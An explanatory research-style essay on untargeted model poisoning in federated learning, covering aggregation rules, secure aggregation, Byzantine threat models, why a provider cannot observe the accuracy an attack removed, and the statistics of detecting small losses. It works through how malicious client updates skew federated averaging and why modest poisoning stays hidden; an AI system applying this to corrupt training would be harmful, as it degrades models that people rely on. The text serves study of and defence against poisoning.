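# Why untargeted model poisoning is hard to detect: the provider cannot observe the accuracy it could have reached

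## What are federated learning and untargeted model poisoning?

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients. The clients are phones in some projects and hospitals or banks in others. The provider, usually a company or a research institution, runs the training from a central computer, called the server. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model, called its update. The server combines the updates into an improved model and starts again. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the name in 2016.

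In an untargeted model poisoning attack, someone who controls some of the clients makes them send harmful updates to lower the model's accuracy on inputs in general. If accuracy falls by only a few percentage points, the provider may mistake the damaged model for the best one the data allow.

The largest known uses are on phones. Google uses federated learning for every production language model that learns from what people type in Gboard, its Android keyboard, according to *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025). Apple has used it for Siri's speech recognition and the iPhone keyboard, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Institutions are mostly at an earlier stage. Swift, the payments-messaging cooperative, ran a trial with 13 banks (Swift, 2025). The federated model was twice as good at spotting known frauds as a model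 trained on one bank's data, though all ten million transactions were artificial. Four American cancer centres opened a shared platform in October 2025, with eight initial projects using data from more than a million patients, according to *Cancer AI Alliance debuts cancer research platform* (Becker's Hospital Review).

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes five steps in a typical round. First, the server selects some clients. Phones usually qualify only while charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi, so that training does not inconvenience their owners. The selected clients then download the current model.

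In the third step, each client trains the model locally, usually by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a few of its examples at a time, calculates which way to move each of the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error on those examples, and shifts the parameters a small step that way. After a set number of these small steps, the client subtracts the parameters it downloaded from the ones it now has, and the difference is its update. In the fourth step, the server combines the updates that have arrived, often without waiting for the slowest clients, and in the fifth it applies the result to the model.

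Daly and colleagues describe 3,000 such rounds for a Japanese-language Gboard model, run over 38 days with 6,500 phones in each. About 35.5 million phones were available at some point during that time, and 8.5 million of them contributed. The server therefore works from a sample of its clients, and the sample is uneven because phones that were often available, or available at unpopular hours, had a better chance of selection.

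The formula by which the server combines the updates is the aggregation rule. The standard one, federated averaging, is a mean in which clients with more data count for more. If K clients take part, and client i has nᵢ training examples and sends the update uᵢ, then

new model = old model + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_K u_K, where wᵢ = nᵢ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K).

A real update is a long list of numbers, one for each parameter. The server averages each parameter separately, so a model with one parameter is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose client A has 100 examples, B has 200 and C has 100, which gives them weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

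| What client C does | A's update | B's update | C's update | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains honestly | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.30 |
| Sends an extreme update | +0.2 | +0.3 | −10 | −2.30 |
| Sends a moderate false update | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.10 |

The extreme update moves the model in the wrong direction, and more than seven times as far as the honest step would have taken it. Changing one client's update by an amount d moves the average by that client's weight times d. Plain averaging does not limit d, so a single client with any weight at all can move the result as far as it likes. With the moderate false update, the model still moves in the right direction, but only a third as far as the honest step would have taken it.

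Robust aggregation rules limit the effect of a minority of malicious updates, but few providers' tools include them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine industrial platforms in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. All nine offer federated averaging, and the survey lists no protection against poisoning for seven of them.

### What the server can observe

Federated learning is designed so that the provider never receives the clients' data in readable form, which makes faults harder to find even when nobody is attacking. In an ordinary data centre, an engineer who suspects a fault can inspect the training set. With federated learning, as Avent and colleagues point out, the provider has no direct way to notice that some phones are inverting the pixels of their images or running words together before they train. The provider also cannot check whether a client's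 labels are correct or its examples are real.

The server may not see the individual updates either. Someone who inspects an update may be able to infer something about the person who typed the text behind it. Many systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In simplified form, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. In the honest row of the table, A's weighted contribution is 0.05 and B's is 0.15. If their shared secret is 7, A sends 7.05 and B sends −6.85. The server adds the two and gets the correct total, 0.20, without learning either contribution.

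The protocol also hides malicious clients. If C had sent its −10 under secure aggregation, the server would have obtained −2.30 but could not have traced it to C. Many defences need to compare individual updates, which is why Avent and colleagues describe a tension between privacy and robustness. However, five of the nine industrial platforms in the survey by Chen and colleagues do not offer secure aggregation, so some providers can inspect what each client sends.

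Google has since moved part of Gboard's training to its servers. Phones now encrypt the training data itself and upload it to a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server whose contents the operator cannot read. According to Daly and colleagues, only programs that Google has published in advance can decrypt the data there, and Google receives only their results. Google therefore still cannot inspect the data it trains on.

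### Phones and institutions

Researchers call federated learning cross-device when the clients are personal devices and cross-silo when they are organisations. Avent and colleagues estimate that cross-device training can involve up to ten billion devices, while cross-silo training typically involves between two and a hundred organisations. The provider knows the identity of a client such as a hospital or bank, which normally takes part in every round. A phone may take part only once in the whole training, without a lasting identifier, and at least 5% of the phones in a round can be expected to drop out before it finishes.

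An attacker's chances differ greatly between the two settings. If all clients have equal amounts of data, one phone among 6,500 has a weight of about 0.015 percent and may never be selected again, while one hospital among ten has a weight of 10 percent in every round. However, *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that hospitals and banks are harder to corrupt because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software.

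Client sampling also makes an attacker's influence vary from round to round. Someone who controlled 1 percent of the 35.5 million phones in the Japanese example, or 355,000 devices, could expect about 65 of them among the 6,500 in an average round. The attacker's share varies more when the samples are small. Chen and colleagues consider a system that selects 10 of its 100 clients at random each round. An attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100 to be 99 percent sure of having at least four selected in a given round.

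### Why honest updates differ

Honest clients send different updates because they have different data, a property called heterogeneity. For example, suppose phones in Finland and Portugal train one next-word model for their keyboards. A phone in Helsinki sends an update that makes Finnish words more likely, while a phone in Lisbon sends one that makes Portuguese words more likely and Finnish words less likely. Both phones are honest, but their updates push some of the same parameters in opposite directions.

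A provider can remove the most obvious of these differences by training a separate model for each language, and the Gboard models that Daly and colleagues describe are each for either Japanese or English. But users of the same language still differ. People in different regions finish the same sentence differently, some emoji are popular with one group and almost unknown in another, and some people type far more than others. The −0.4 in the last row of the table could just as well have come from an honest phone whose owner writes in a dialect that the other two owners never use.

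The mix also changes over time. Phones tend to be idle and charging at night, so the countries a round's clients come from depend partly on when the round takes place.

Heterogeneity makes training slower and less stable because each client is in effect training toward a somewhat different objective. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard dataset in which each client holds one person's handwriting. The writers differ in style and in how much they contributed, and models converge less steadily on this dataset than on simpler datasets of digits.

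It is also a large part of the reason to use federated learning. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) simulated five banks that each met a different mix of frauds. The models were scored by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards catching frauds and penalises false alarms. Models trained at a single bank averaged 0.643, the federated model reached 0.903, and a model trained on all the data in one place reached 0.925. Each bank gained from the frauds that only the others had seen. Roth and colleagues did not test poisoning, and they assumed that all five banks were honest.

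### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker wants. A backdoor makes the model fail only on inputs with a chosen feature. In an example from Avent and colleagues, a model labels green cars as birds but otherwise recognises images correctly. The attacker needs the model's ordinary accuracy to stay intact, because a visible drop might reveal the attack. Untargeted poisoning aims to lower accuracy for every user of the model, whatever their inputs. Some attacks share features of both types, such as one that ruins the model for everyone except one small group of clients.

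Attacks also differ in where the attacker interferes. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training examples, for instance by giving them wrong labels, and the client's software then trains on them as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself and can send any numbers. Model poisoning is at least as powerful, because corrupted data do harm only through the update they produce, and the attacker could send that update directly. Avent and colleagues suspected that model poisoning is strictly more powerful but knew of no proof. However, feeding a phone false data is easier than taking over its software, so data poisoning may be possible on many more devices. Google's newer design, in which phones upload data and the server does the training, should limit a malicious phone to data poisoning, because the phone no longer has an update to falsify.

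### Why theorists treat an attacker as a broken machine

Much of the mathematics of poisoning comes from the older problem of keeping a network of computers working when some of them fail. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described this problem through a story about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors. A Byzantine fault has since meant one in which the faulty machine may do anything, including stopping, sending random numbers, or sending the message that does the most damage.

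In the Byzantine model of federated learning, m of the n clients in a round can send any update, while the rest compute theirs correctly. Theorists usually let the m Byzantine updates depend on the honest ones, as if the attacker had read those first and coordinated all the malicious clients. A guarantee for the aggregation rule has to hold for every possible choice of the m updates.

This definition covers both deliberate attackers and defective phones. The server receives only numbers, and it cannot tell from them whether any harm was intended. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that untargeted attacks and Byzantine failures do not differ for the purpose of detection. A narrower definition of attackers would also require guessing their methods, and the guarantee would no longer hold once an attacker used a different one.

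This threat model can assume a much stronger attacker than a provider would face in practice. Chen and colleagues consider it impractical for an attacker to obtain the honest clients' updates in time to use them, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest client and might then miss the deadline for sending its own update. Against an attacker without those updates, a provider may be able to do better than the worst-case theoretical guarantees.

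## Why can the provider not see the accuracy it has lost?

An attack that lowers accuracy by a few percentage points can stay hidden because the provider does not know how accurate the model would otherwise have been. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue this using FEMNIST, a public dataset of handwritten digits and letters. Federated learning can reach 85 percent accuracy on it, and untargeted attacks lower that to between 78 and 82 percent, depending on how many clients the attacker controls. They write that the provider will never know 85 percent was possible and will assume the lower figure is the best achievable.

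The argument has three separate premises:

- The loss is small, a few percentage points.
- No reliable benchmark exists for the application, that is, no trustworthy figure from elsewhere for what such a model should score on such data.
- The provider infers the ceiling from its own result.

The premise about benchmarks fails in the paper's own example, because FEMNIST is a benchmark. The 85 percent comes from earlier work by Sashank Reddi and colleagues, and anyone whose model got 79 percent on the dataset could look up that higher figure. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) used a benchmark in much this way in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. They trained a model on Fashion-MNIST, a public set of clothing images, until it reached 91 percent. They could set that target in advance because the same model scores 91.7 percent when it trains on all the data in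 one place.

A real service has no published accuracy score to compare its model against. Outside researchers cannot train a model on what Gboard's users type and publish its accuracy, and Shejwalkar and colleagues used public datasets because the real ones are proprietary. It is therefore plausible that providers of real services cannot tell what accuracy they could have reached, even though FEMNIST is a poor illustration of this.

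The argument assumes that the provider mistakes its own result for the ceiling, but Shejwalkar and colleagues offer no evidence for this. They measured how much attacks reduce accuracy, not whether an engineer who looked at the result would notice. The argument also doesn't need such a strong assumption. A careful engineer might well conclude that this run reached 80 percent and that the true ceiling is unknown, but would still have no particular reason to suspect an attack, which is enough for the attacker.

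Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest commercial rivalry as a motive for such a modest attack. A company could gain an advantage by making a competitor's service slightly but noticeably worse. Customers can notice a loss that the provider misses, because they can try two keyboards and see which they prefer. The provider of the worse keyboard may learn that it is behind, but it can attribute this to the rival's better engineers or larger user base.

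The motive looks weaker given the paper's account of what an attack on phones would cost. The attacker would have to buy devices at about $25 each and break into them, or pay for access to a large network of hijacked ones. A skilled team might then have to keep updating the malicious software to match the provider's changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the same team could instead steal passwords or commit advertising or bank fraud. They name no company that has poisoned a rival's model.

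### One observation, two unknowns

Statisticians describe this kind of missing comparison with potential outcomes. A doctor can measure a patient's blood pressure after the patient takes a drug, but nobody can measure what it would have been at that same moment without the drug. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

A training run also has two potential outcomes. Let A₀ be the accuracy that the run would reach if every client were honest, which is the attainable accuracy. Let A₁ be the accuracy that the same run would reach under the attack. The accuracy loss is then

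L = A₀ − A₁.

The provider observes a single number, A. It equals A₀ if nobody attacked and A₁ if somebody did.

The provider is worse off than the doctor, who at least knows whether the patient took the drug, because it does not know whether the accuracy it measures is the accuracy with poisoning or without it. Medical researchers can also estimate a drug's average effect without seeing both outcomes for any patient, by giving the drug to a random half of a large group and comparing the average outcomes of the two halves. A provider cannot randomly choose which of its runs an attacker will poison, and it may have only one run.

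Suppose the finished model scores 80 percent. Each row of this table fits that result equally well.

| What happened | Attainable accuracy | Accuracy loss (points) | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80% | 0 | 80% |
| A weak attack | 82% | 2 | 80% |
| A stronger attack | 85% | 5 | 80% |

If there was an attack, the provider knows only that the accuracy it could have reached minus the accuracy it lost is 80 percent (A₀ − L = 80), so it cannot work out either value. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so the loss could be anything up to 20 points. The provider may find further clues in the individual updates if it can see them, but theorists have proved that in some cases malicious updates look identical to those from honest participants with different data.

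Outside knowledge, such as a benchmark, can narrow the range of accuracies the provider thinks attainable. Suppose experience with similar models leads the provider to expect an attainable accuracy between 75 and 90 percent, with every value equally likely, and suppose an attack would lower accuracy by 5 points. The score would then fall between 75 and 90 percent without an attack and between 70 and 85 percent with one. A score of 80 is equally likely in both cases, so a provider that put the chance of an attack at 1 percent before training should still put it at 1 percent afterwards. But if a good benchmark had put the attainable accuracy between 84 and 86 percent, the provider could tell from a score of 80 that something had gone wrong.

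### Innocent reasons for a low score

Even then, the cause may be that the task is harder than the provider thought, rather than an attack. FEMNIST has 62 classes, one for each digit, capital letter and lowercase letter, and in many people's handwriting a zero, a capital O and a lowercase o look the same. No model can classify all of these correctly, and nobody knows exactly what share of them is impossible to tell apart.

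The data may also be poor. Clients may have too few examples, or their examples may have the hidden faults described earlier.

The engineers may also have tuned the training badly, for example by choosing steps that are too large or stopping after too few rounds. In ordinary machine learning, they would try other settings and keep the best. This is slow in federated training on phones because each run can take weeks. The Japanese Gboard model described earlier took 38 days.

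A defence can also lower accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR10, a public set of small photographs, with 1,000 simulated clients. Plain averaging reached 86.6 percent accuracy. Taking the median of the clients' values for each parameter reached 84.2 percent, and Bulyan, a more elaborate robust aggregation rule, reached 81.1 percent. A provider that adopted Bulyan would lose 5.5 points even without an attacker, about as much as the attack in the FEMNIST example removes.

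Repeating the training would not distinguish these causes from an attack, because the same malicious clients could take part again. Comparing the result with a run known to contain no malicious clients would let the provider tell them apart, but to arrange such a run with the same population of clients, the provider would have to know which clients are honest. If it knew that, it could exclude the others and would hardly need the comparison.

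### How researchers measure the loss

Researchers can estimate the lost accuracy because they simulate the whole system. They hold all the data and decide which clients are malicious, so they can train once with the attack and once without it. They usually measure the damage as the difference in accuracy between the two runs, which also includes some chance variation.

Shejwalkar and colleagues define attack impact as the model's highest accuracy in any round without an attack, minus its highest accuracy in any round under the attack. Chen and colleagues object to measures that rest on a single point in training, because the damage can fluctuate from round to round. They define utility degradation as the normally trained model's accuracy minus the attacked model's in each round, then calculate its average and how widely it varies over the last tenth of the rounds.

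The two measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of runs. Suppose training lasts 40 rounds and both runs reach their highest accuracy in the last tenth, rounds 37 to 40.

| Round | Clean run | Attacked run | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 84% | 81% | 3 |
| 38 | 85% | 79% | 6 |
| 39 | 85% | 82% | 3 |
| 40 | 84% | 78% | 6 |

The attack impact is 85 − 82 = 3 points. The average utility degradation is (3 + 6 + 3 + 6) / 4 = 4.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Attack impact suits a provider that tests the model after every round and deploys the best version. The average is closer to the accuracy a provider would lose by stopping at an arbitrary late round.

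A real provider under attack has only the column for the attacked run, so it can calculate neither figure. It can therefore only partly follow the advice of Chen and colleagues, who recommend that providers track instability over time and "suspicious utility loss". A provider can see instability in a single run, here as a score that swings between 78 and 82 percent, but it needs the clean run to calculate utility loss as they define it. At most it can see a fall from its own earlier scores.

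Even researchers who have clean runs can report different figures for the attainable accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the accuracy on FEMNIST without an attack as 85 percent in their argument about detection, 83.4 percent in their introduction, 82.3 percent in their main results and 82.4 percent in an appendix. The preprint and the version accepted for the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy contain the same figures. A model that scored 82 percent, the top of the range in their example, would have lost 3 points measured against 85 percent, 1.4 points against 83.4 percent, and 0.3 points against 82.3 percent.

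Differences in training probably explain some of this spread. Another group trained the model that reached 85 percent, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues usually split each of the 3,400 writers' data into ten parts to imitate a larger population of phones, which may have made training harder. They also tried splitting the data into fewer parts, which might explain the difference between 83.4 and 82.3 percent. The gap is wider for Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, where the clean accuracy is 85.4 percent in the introduction and 81.2 percent in the appendix.

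These discrepancies make the size of the loss in the FEMNIST example doubtful, but they fit the argument. Specialists with a public dataset and full control over every client arrived at attainable accuracies 2.7 points apart. A provider with private data and only one run is unlikely to know its own attainable accuracy more precisely.

### Are backdoors harder to notice?

Researchers who work on backdoors commonly take the opposite view of untargeted attacks. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes untargeted attacks as easier to detect because they reduce the model's overall performance. It describes backdoors as harder to detect because the defender often does not know in advance what the attacker is after. Two years later, Peter Kairouz of Google also co-wrote *Back to the Drawing Board*, which takes the other side.

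Others make the claim more strongly or more weakly. Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, writes that the server can easily detect and correct an attempt to ruin the model's accuracy. According to *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2021), monitoring accuracy on validation data makes such attacks easy to detect, but only to some extent. Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, still call untargeted attacks relatively easy to detect, and Nguyen and colleagues consider backdoors harder to detect than attacks that give training examples wrong labels. Sun and colleagues and Nakada and colleagues give the claim as a reason to study backdoors, but their experiments are on backdoors and do not test it.

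The claim is right about an attack that wrecks the model. Random guessing among FEMNIST's 62 classes would get fewer than 2 percent of the characters right. If a model's accuracy fell suddenly from 80 percent to 5, the provider could tell that something was wrong without a clean run for comparison, because the score would be far below both the previous round's and anything plausible for the task.

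An attack that lowers accuracy by 5 points from the first round onwards need not produce either sign. Accuracy climbs as usual and levels off at 80 percent instead of the 85 percent it could have reached. The provider has no earlier, better version of the model for comparison. If the attack began only after the model had reached 85 percent, the provider would have such a version and might notice a lasting fall of 5 points. Sun and colleagues define an untargeted attack as one that keeps the model from near-optimal performance, so to recognise such an attack by its result, a provider would have to know roughly what the optimum is.

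An attacker who wants to stay hidden can do only limited damage, because the accuracy loss has to fit within the provider's uncertainty about the attainable accuracy. A provider that would find any accuracy from 75 to 90 percent plausible might overlook a loss of 5 points but is unlikely to overlook one of 40.

The provider also cannot repair a loss just by noticing it. Nakada and colleagues mention retraining as a remedy, but the malicious clients can attack the new run too unless the provider has identified and removed them. Gilbert claims that the server can correct the damage, but this also requires identifying the malicious clients. Secure aggregation, the subject of Gilbert's thesis, makes that harder because it hides the individual updates.

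A server that can see individual updates could test the accuracy of each one. Bhagoji and colleagues consider a check in which the server applies one client's update to one copy of the current model and the other clients' combined updates to another, then flags the client if its copy is much less accurate. They note that a threshold strict enough to catch subtle attacks may also flag honest clients, whose results vary naturally.

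That variation can be extreme. In an experiment in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), the shared model had reached 91 percent accuracy on an image task. Over the next 100 rounds, 28 of the 100 participants at least once submitted a model that scored only 10 percent, the lowest score of all. Excluding all such contributions would have produced a poor shared model. The check also compares clients only with one another. Both versions start from the current model, so damage from earlier rounds is in both and the comparison does not reveal it.

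A backdoor is hard to detect for a different reason. It barely changes ordinary accuracy, so even a provider with a perfect clean run to compare against would see little difference. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) measured this with an image model trained for 50 rounds by federated averaging. Stronger attacks made the model misclassify more of the images that carried the trigger, the feature that activates the backdoor, but its final accuracy on 5,000 ordinary images stayed within 0.8 points of the run without an attack. To find the backdoor, the provider would have to test inputs that carry the trigger, and it does not know which those are.

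An untargeted loss of 5 points is therefore much easier to notice than a backdoor if the provider has a clean run to compare with. Without one, ordinary accuracy figures may reveal neither attack, and a backdoor may even be easier to discover by accident. If a model keeps labelling green cars as birds, users may report a pattern that an engineer can reproduce. An untargeted attack that lowers accuracy by 5 points makes one more answer in twenty wrong, and the extra errors can be scattered among the mistakes the model would have made anyway.

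## How small a loss can be told from ordinary variation?

Measured accuracy varies even without an attack, so a provider with a clean run to compare against would still miss some losses. Some of the variation comes from testing, because the same model scores differently on different sets of examples. The rest comes from training, which involves many random choices, so two clean runs rarely produce equally accurate models.

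### Error in measuring one model

A test set is only a sample of what users will give the model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, treats the questions in a test as drawn from a larger population that nobody sees. The same reasoning applies to photographs or keyboard sentences. If the model would get a share p of that whole population right, and the provider draws n examples independently, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

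√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a model that is right 82 percent of the time, p(1 − p) is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476. The standard error is 1.2 percentage points with 1,000 test examples and 0.4 points with 10,000. A measurement usually lands within two standard errors of the true value, so 1,000 examples measure the model's accuracy to within about 2.4 points.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) repeatedly redrew the data for three classification tasks and found that this formula matched the resulting variation reasonably well. But the formula assumes that the model's errors are independent, and federated test data are clustered by client. A keyboard model that fails on one sentence in a dialect will probably fail on the same person's next sentence too. Suppose the 1,000 examples are 50 sentences from each of 20 people, and the correlation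 between two results for the same person is 0.1. The standard error then grows by a factor of √(1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 2.4, to about 3 points.

More test data make this figure more precise but don't show the attainable accuracy, because every example tests the model the provider already has. With a million independent examples, the provider could establish that its model scores 80 percent, to within a tenth of a percentage point, and still not know how high it could have scored.

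### Testing on clients' devices

The server usually has no test data of its own, according to *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2023). It sends the model to some clients, which test it on their own data and report the results. A random selection of clients may not represent the population the provider cares about.

Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022), in *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, measured how testing on a small sample of clients affects tuning, the search for good training settings. They tried 16 random combinations of settings, picked the one that looked best on a sample of clients, and then checked that choice on all the clients set aside for testing. Small samples led to worse choices, raising the median error rate by up to 8 percent on CIFAR10 and up to 2 percent on three other datasets, including FEMNIST. With samples of about 100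 clients, the problem nearly disappeared. Noisy testing can therefore lower the final model's accuracy as well as make it harder to measure, and a provider could lose a few points this way without any attacker.

Biased samples did more harm than small ones. Phones that take part often may be those where the model works well, and Kuo and colleagues imitated this by favouring clients with high accuracy. On CIFAR10, some settings gave a poor model that still made no mistakes on a few clients. With small, strongly biased samples, the search picked settings with an error rate of 90 percent, no better than guessing among the ten classes.

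Under differential privacy, the server adds further random noise to each result so that nobody can tell whether a particular client contributed. In the simple version that Kuo and colleagues used, the noise in each accuracy figure follows a Laplace distribution with scale M / (ε|S|), where M is the number of evaluations, |S| is the number of clients in each, and ε is the privacy budget, with smaller values giving stricter protection. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale. With ε = 1 and 100 clients, the noise in a single evaluation has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. If the provider compares 16 settings under the same total budget, the standard deviation for each figure rises to 23 points, and reducing it to 0.2 would take 10,000 clients per evaluation. Kuo and colleagues note that more sophisticated methods may need less noise.

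Malicious clients can also report false scores, but a small group can hide only a small loss this way. If 1 percent of the testers claim 100 percent accuracy for a model whose true accuracy is 80 percent, a simple average rises by 0.2 points. Raising the average to 85 percent would take a quarter of the testers making the same claim.

### Variation between runs

The best measurements of random variation between training runs come from ordinary, centralised learning, where each run takes little compute. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image model 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, the number that determines choices such as the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples. After 64 passes through the data, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs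 differed by 1.4 points. After only four passes, the standard deviation was 0.56 points and the range was 6.6. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, ran 500 seeds on the same dataset and found that scores around 90.5 percent were as common as scores around 91.0 percent, so the seed alone can account for a difference of half a point.

Most of that spread comes from which images happen to be in the test set. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves. After long training, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Jordan estimates that accuracy on unlimited new data would vary between such runs by 0.033 points.

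This near-perfect repeatability disappears when training is short or unstable, or when the test data differ from the training data. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the standard deviation was 2.24 points, and he estimated that it would still be 2.08 with unlimited test data. An image model trained on photographs varied by 0.034 points on new photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Federated models are often used on data that differ from their training data, so the smallest of these figures are probably too low for them.

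Changing only the seed also leaves out other sources of variation. Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source at a time across five tasks. Redrawing the data caused the most variance, and changing the starting parameters generally caused less than half as much. Repeating the search for good settings caused about as much variance as changing the starting parameters.

*BlazeFL* (Azuma and Nishio, 2026) repeated the same federated training on CIFAR-10 ten times in Flower, a popular simulator. Final accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.24 points without fixed seeds and still varied by 0.18 points with a fixed seed. Part of this variation arises because simulators process clients in parallel and may add up their updates in the order they finish. Computers round each sum, so a different order gives a slightly different model, and the differences grow as training continues. These runs lasted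 five rounds and each client had two of the ten classes, so longer training on clients with more similar data may vary less.

Scarce labels can make the spread much larger. *Robust Training of Federated Models with Extremely Label Deficiency* (2024) tested federated averaging with three seeds, which changed both the starting model and the clients selected in each round. The deviation across seeds was 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, 3.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 5.1 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Results for medical models also vary between seeds. *MedFL-Stress* (2026) trained brain-tumour models with five seeds and warns that a single seed can mislead in either direction. Under one of its four methods, the worst-served hospital's score had a 95 percent interval of ±0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1.

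How the data are divided among clients can affect accuracy far more than the random seed does. In *FedGPS* (2025), one method's accuracy, averaged over three seeds, ranged from 67.2 to 86.0 percent across five divisions of the data. Changing the seed usually moved the result by only a point or two. A published score for the same kind of model may therefore be a poor guide to what a provider's own clients could achieve.

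Software details can lower accuracy as much as an attack does. In *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026) trained a federated model to recognise pet breeds. A common setting discards the last, incomplete batch of examples on each client. Because their clients went through the data in the same order every round, the same 20.7 percent of the examples were never used for training. Keeping those examples raised the final accuracy by 6.13 points, more than the attack removes in the FEMNIST example. An engineer who had missed the setting would have seen a model that trained normally but levelled off at a lower accuracy than it could have reached.

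### The smallest loss a comparison can reveal

Suppose a provider had K clean runs and knew that the accuracy of such runs has a standard deviation of s. It could compare a suspect run's accuracy with the average of the clean runs. The suspect run's accuracy has a standard deviation of s and the average has one of s/√K, so the difference has a standard deviation of s√(1 + 1/K).

By the usual 5 percent convention (two-sided), the provider would raise an alarm when the difference exceeded 1.96 of these standard deviations. To cross that threshold 80 percent of the time, an attack has to cost another 0.84 standard deviations. The smallest loss the provider would catch four times out of five is therefore

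(1.96 + 0.84) × s√(1 + 1/K) = 2.8 s√(1 + 1/K).

With s = 0.5 points and five clean runs, the smallest detectable loss is 2.8 × 0.5 × √1.2, or 1.5 points. The table applies the same formula to some of the measured spreads.

| Spread between honest runs (s) | Detectable loss, 1 clean run | 5 clean runs | Unlimited clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 points (Jordan, long centralised training) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
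| 0.5 points (illustration) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1.24 points (Azuma and Nishio, no fixed seed) | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 5.06 points (SVHN with few labels) | 20.0 | 15.5 | 14.2 |

After the first few clean runs, adding more barely improves detection, because there is still only one suspect run. Clean runs are also slow to collect. Five consecutive runs, each as long as the 38-day Gboard run, would take more than six months. With five clean runs, the provider can detect a loss of 5 points if s is below about 1.6.

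These figures are optimistic. If the provider had to estimate s from the same five runs, it would need a stricter threshold, and the smallest detectable loss would rise from 1.5 points to about 2. Testing adds its own error if each run faces a fresh set of examples. Suppose the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the provider tests each model on 1,000 new examples, with a standard error of 1.2 points. The combined spread is √(0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.3 points, and the smallest detectable loss with five clean runs rises to 4 points. With 10,000 examples per test it would be 1.9 points, but more test data help only because the provider has clean runs to compare with.

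The calculation also depends on the clean runs having no malicious clients. If the same attackers had taken part in those runs, the attack would lower accuracy on both sides of the comparison.

### Can the ceiling be predicted?

A provider without clean runs might try to calculate the attainable accuracy instead. One way is to extrapolate a learning curve, which shows how accuracy improves with more data or longer training. Researchers often fit a power law,

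accuracy = α − βn^(−γ),

where n is the amount of data or training and α is the plateau that the curve approaches.

Evidence on how well this works is mixed. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) fitted such curves to chest X-ray classifiers and found that the slope at only 50 training examples correlated strongly with the eventual plateau. A strong correlation means the slope can help predict which classifiers will end up better, but each prediction could still be several points off. The review *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes the accuracy of extrapolation as variable.

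Newer methods learn the typical shape of a curve from earlier runs. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) tested one on LCBench, a collection of training curves from 35 datasets with 2,000 settings each. The method clearly beat both power laws and a model trained specially for the task, especially early in training. But the scores are relative to a baseline that assumes accuracy will stay at its last observed value, so a provider can't tell from them how many points of error to expect.

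Scaling laws extend the same idea to larger models. They predict a model's loss, a measure of how little probability it gives to the right answers, from results with smaller models or less data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) retrained eight translation models with four seeds each, and the standard deviation of the final loss averaged only 0.002 to 0.006, depending on the test set. This consistency makes small departures from a prediction easier to notice, but it doesn't show that the prediction is equally accurate. A given change in loss also doesn't correspond to a fixed change in accuracy.

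A different approach estimates the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on the data. Suppose ten people label one of FEMNIST's ambiguous characters, and five call it a capital O, three a lowercase o and two a zero. If those shares reflect the true odds, the best possible answer is "capital O", and it is wrong half the time. Averaging this error rate over many characters gives the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) notes that the estimate depends on what the labellers saw. The original CIFAR-10 labels behave as if people had seen the larger originals of the images, whereas a later set came from people who saw the small, blurry versions. These people were less certain, which makes the estimated Bayes error unreasonably high.

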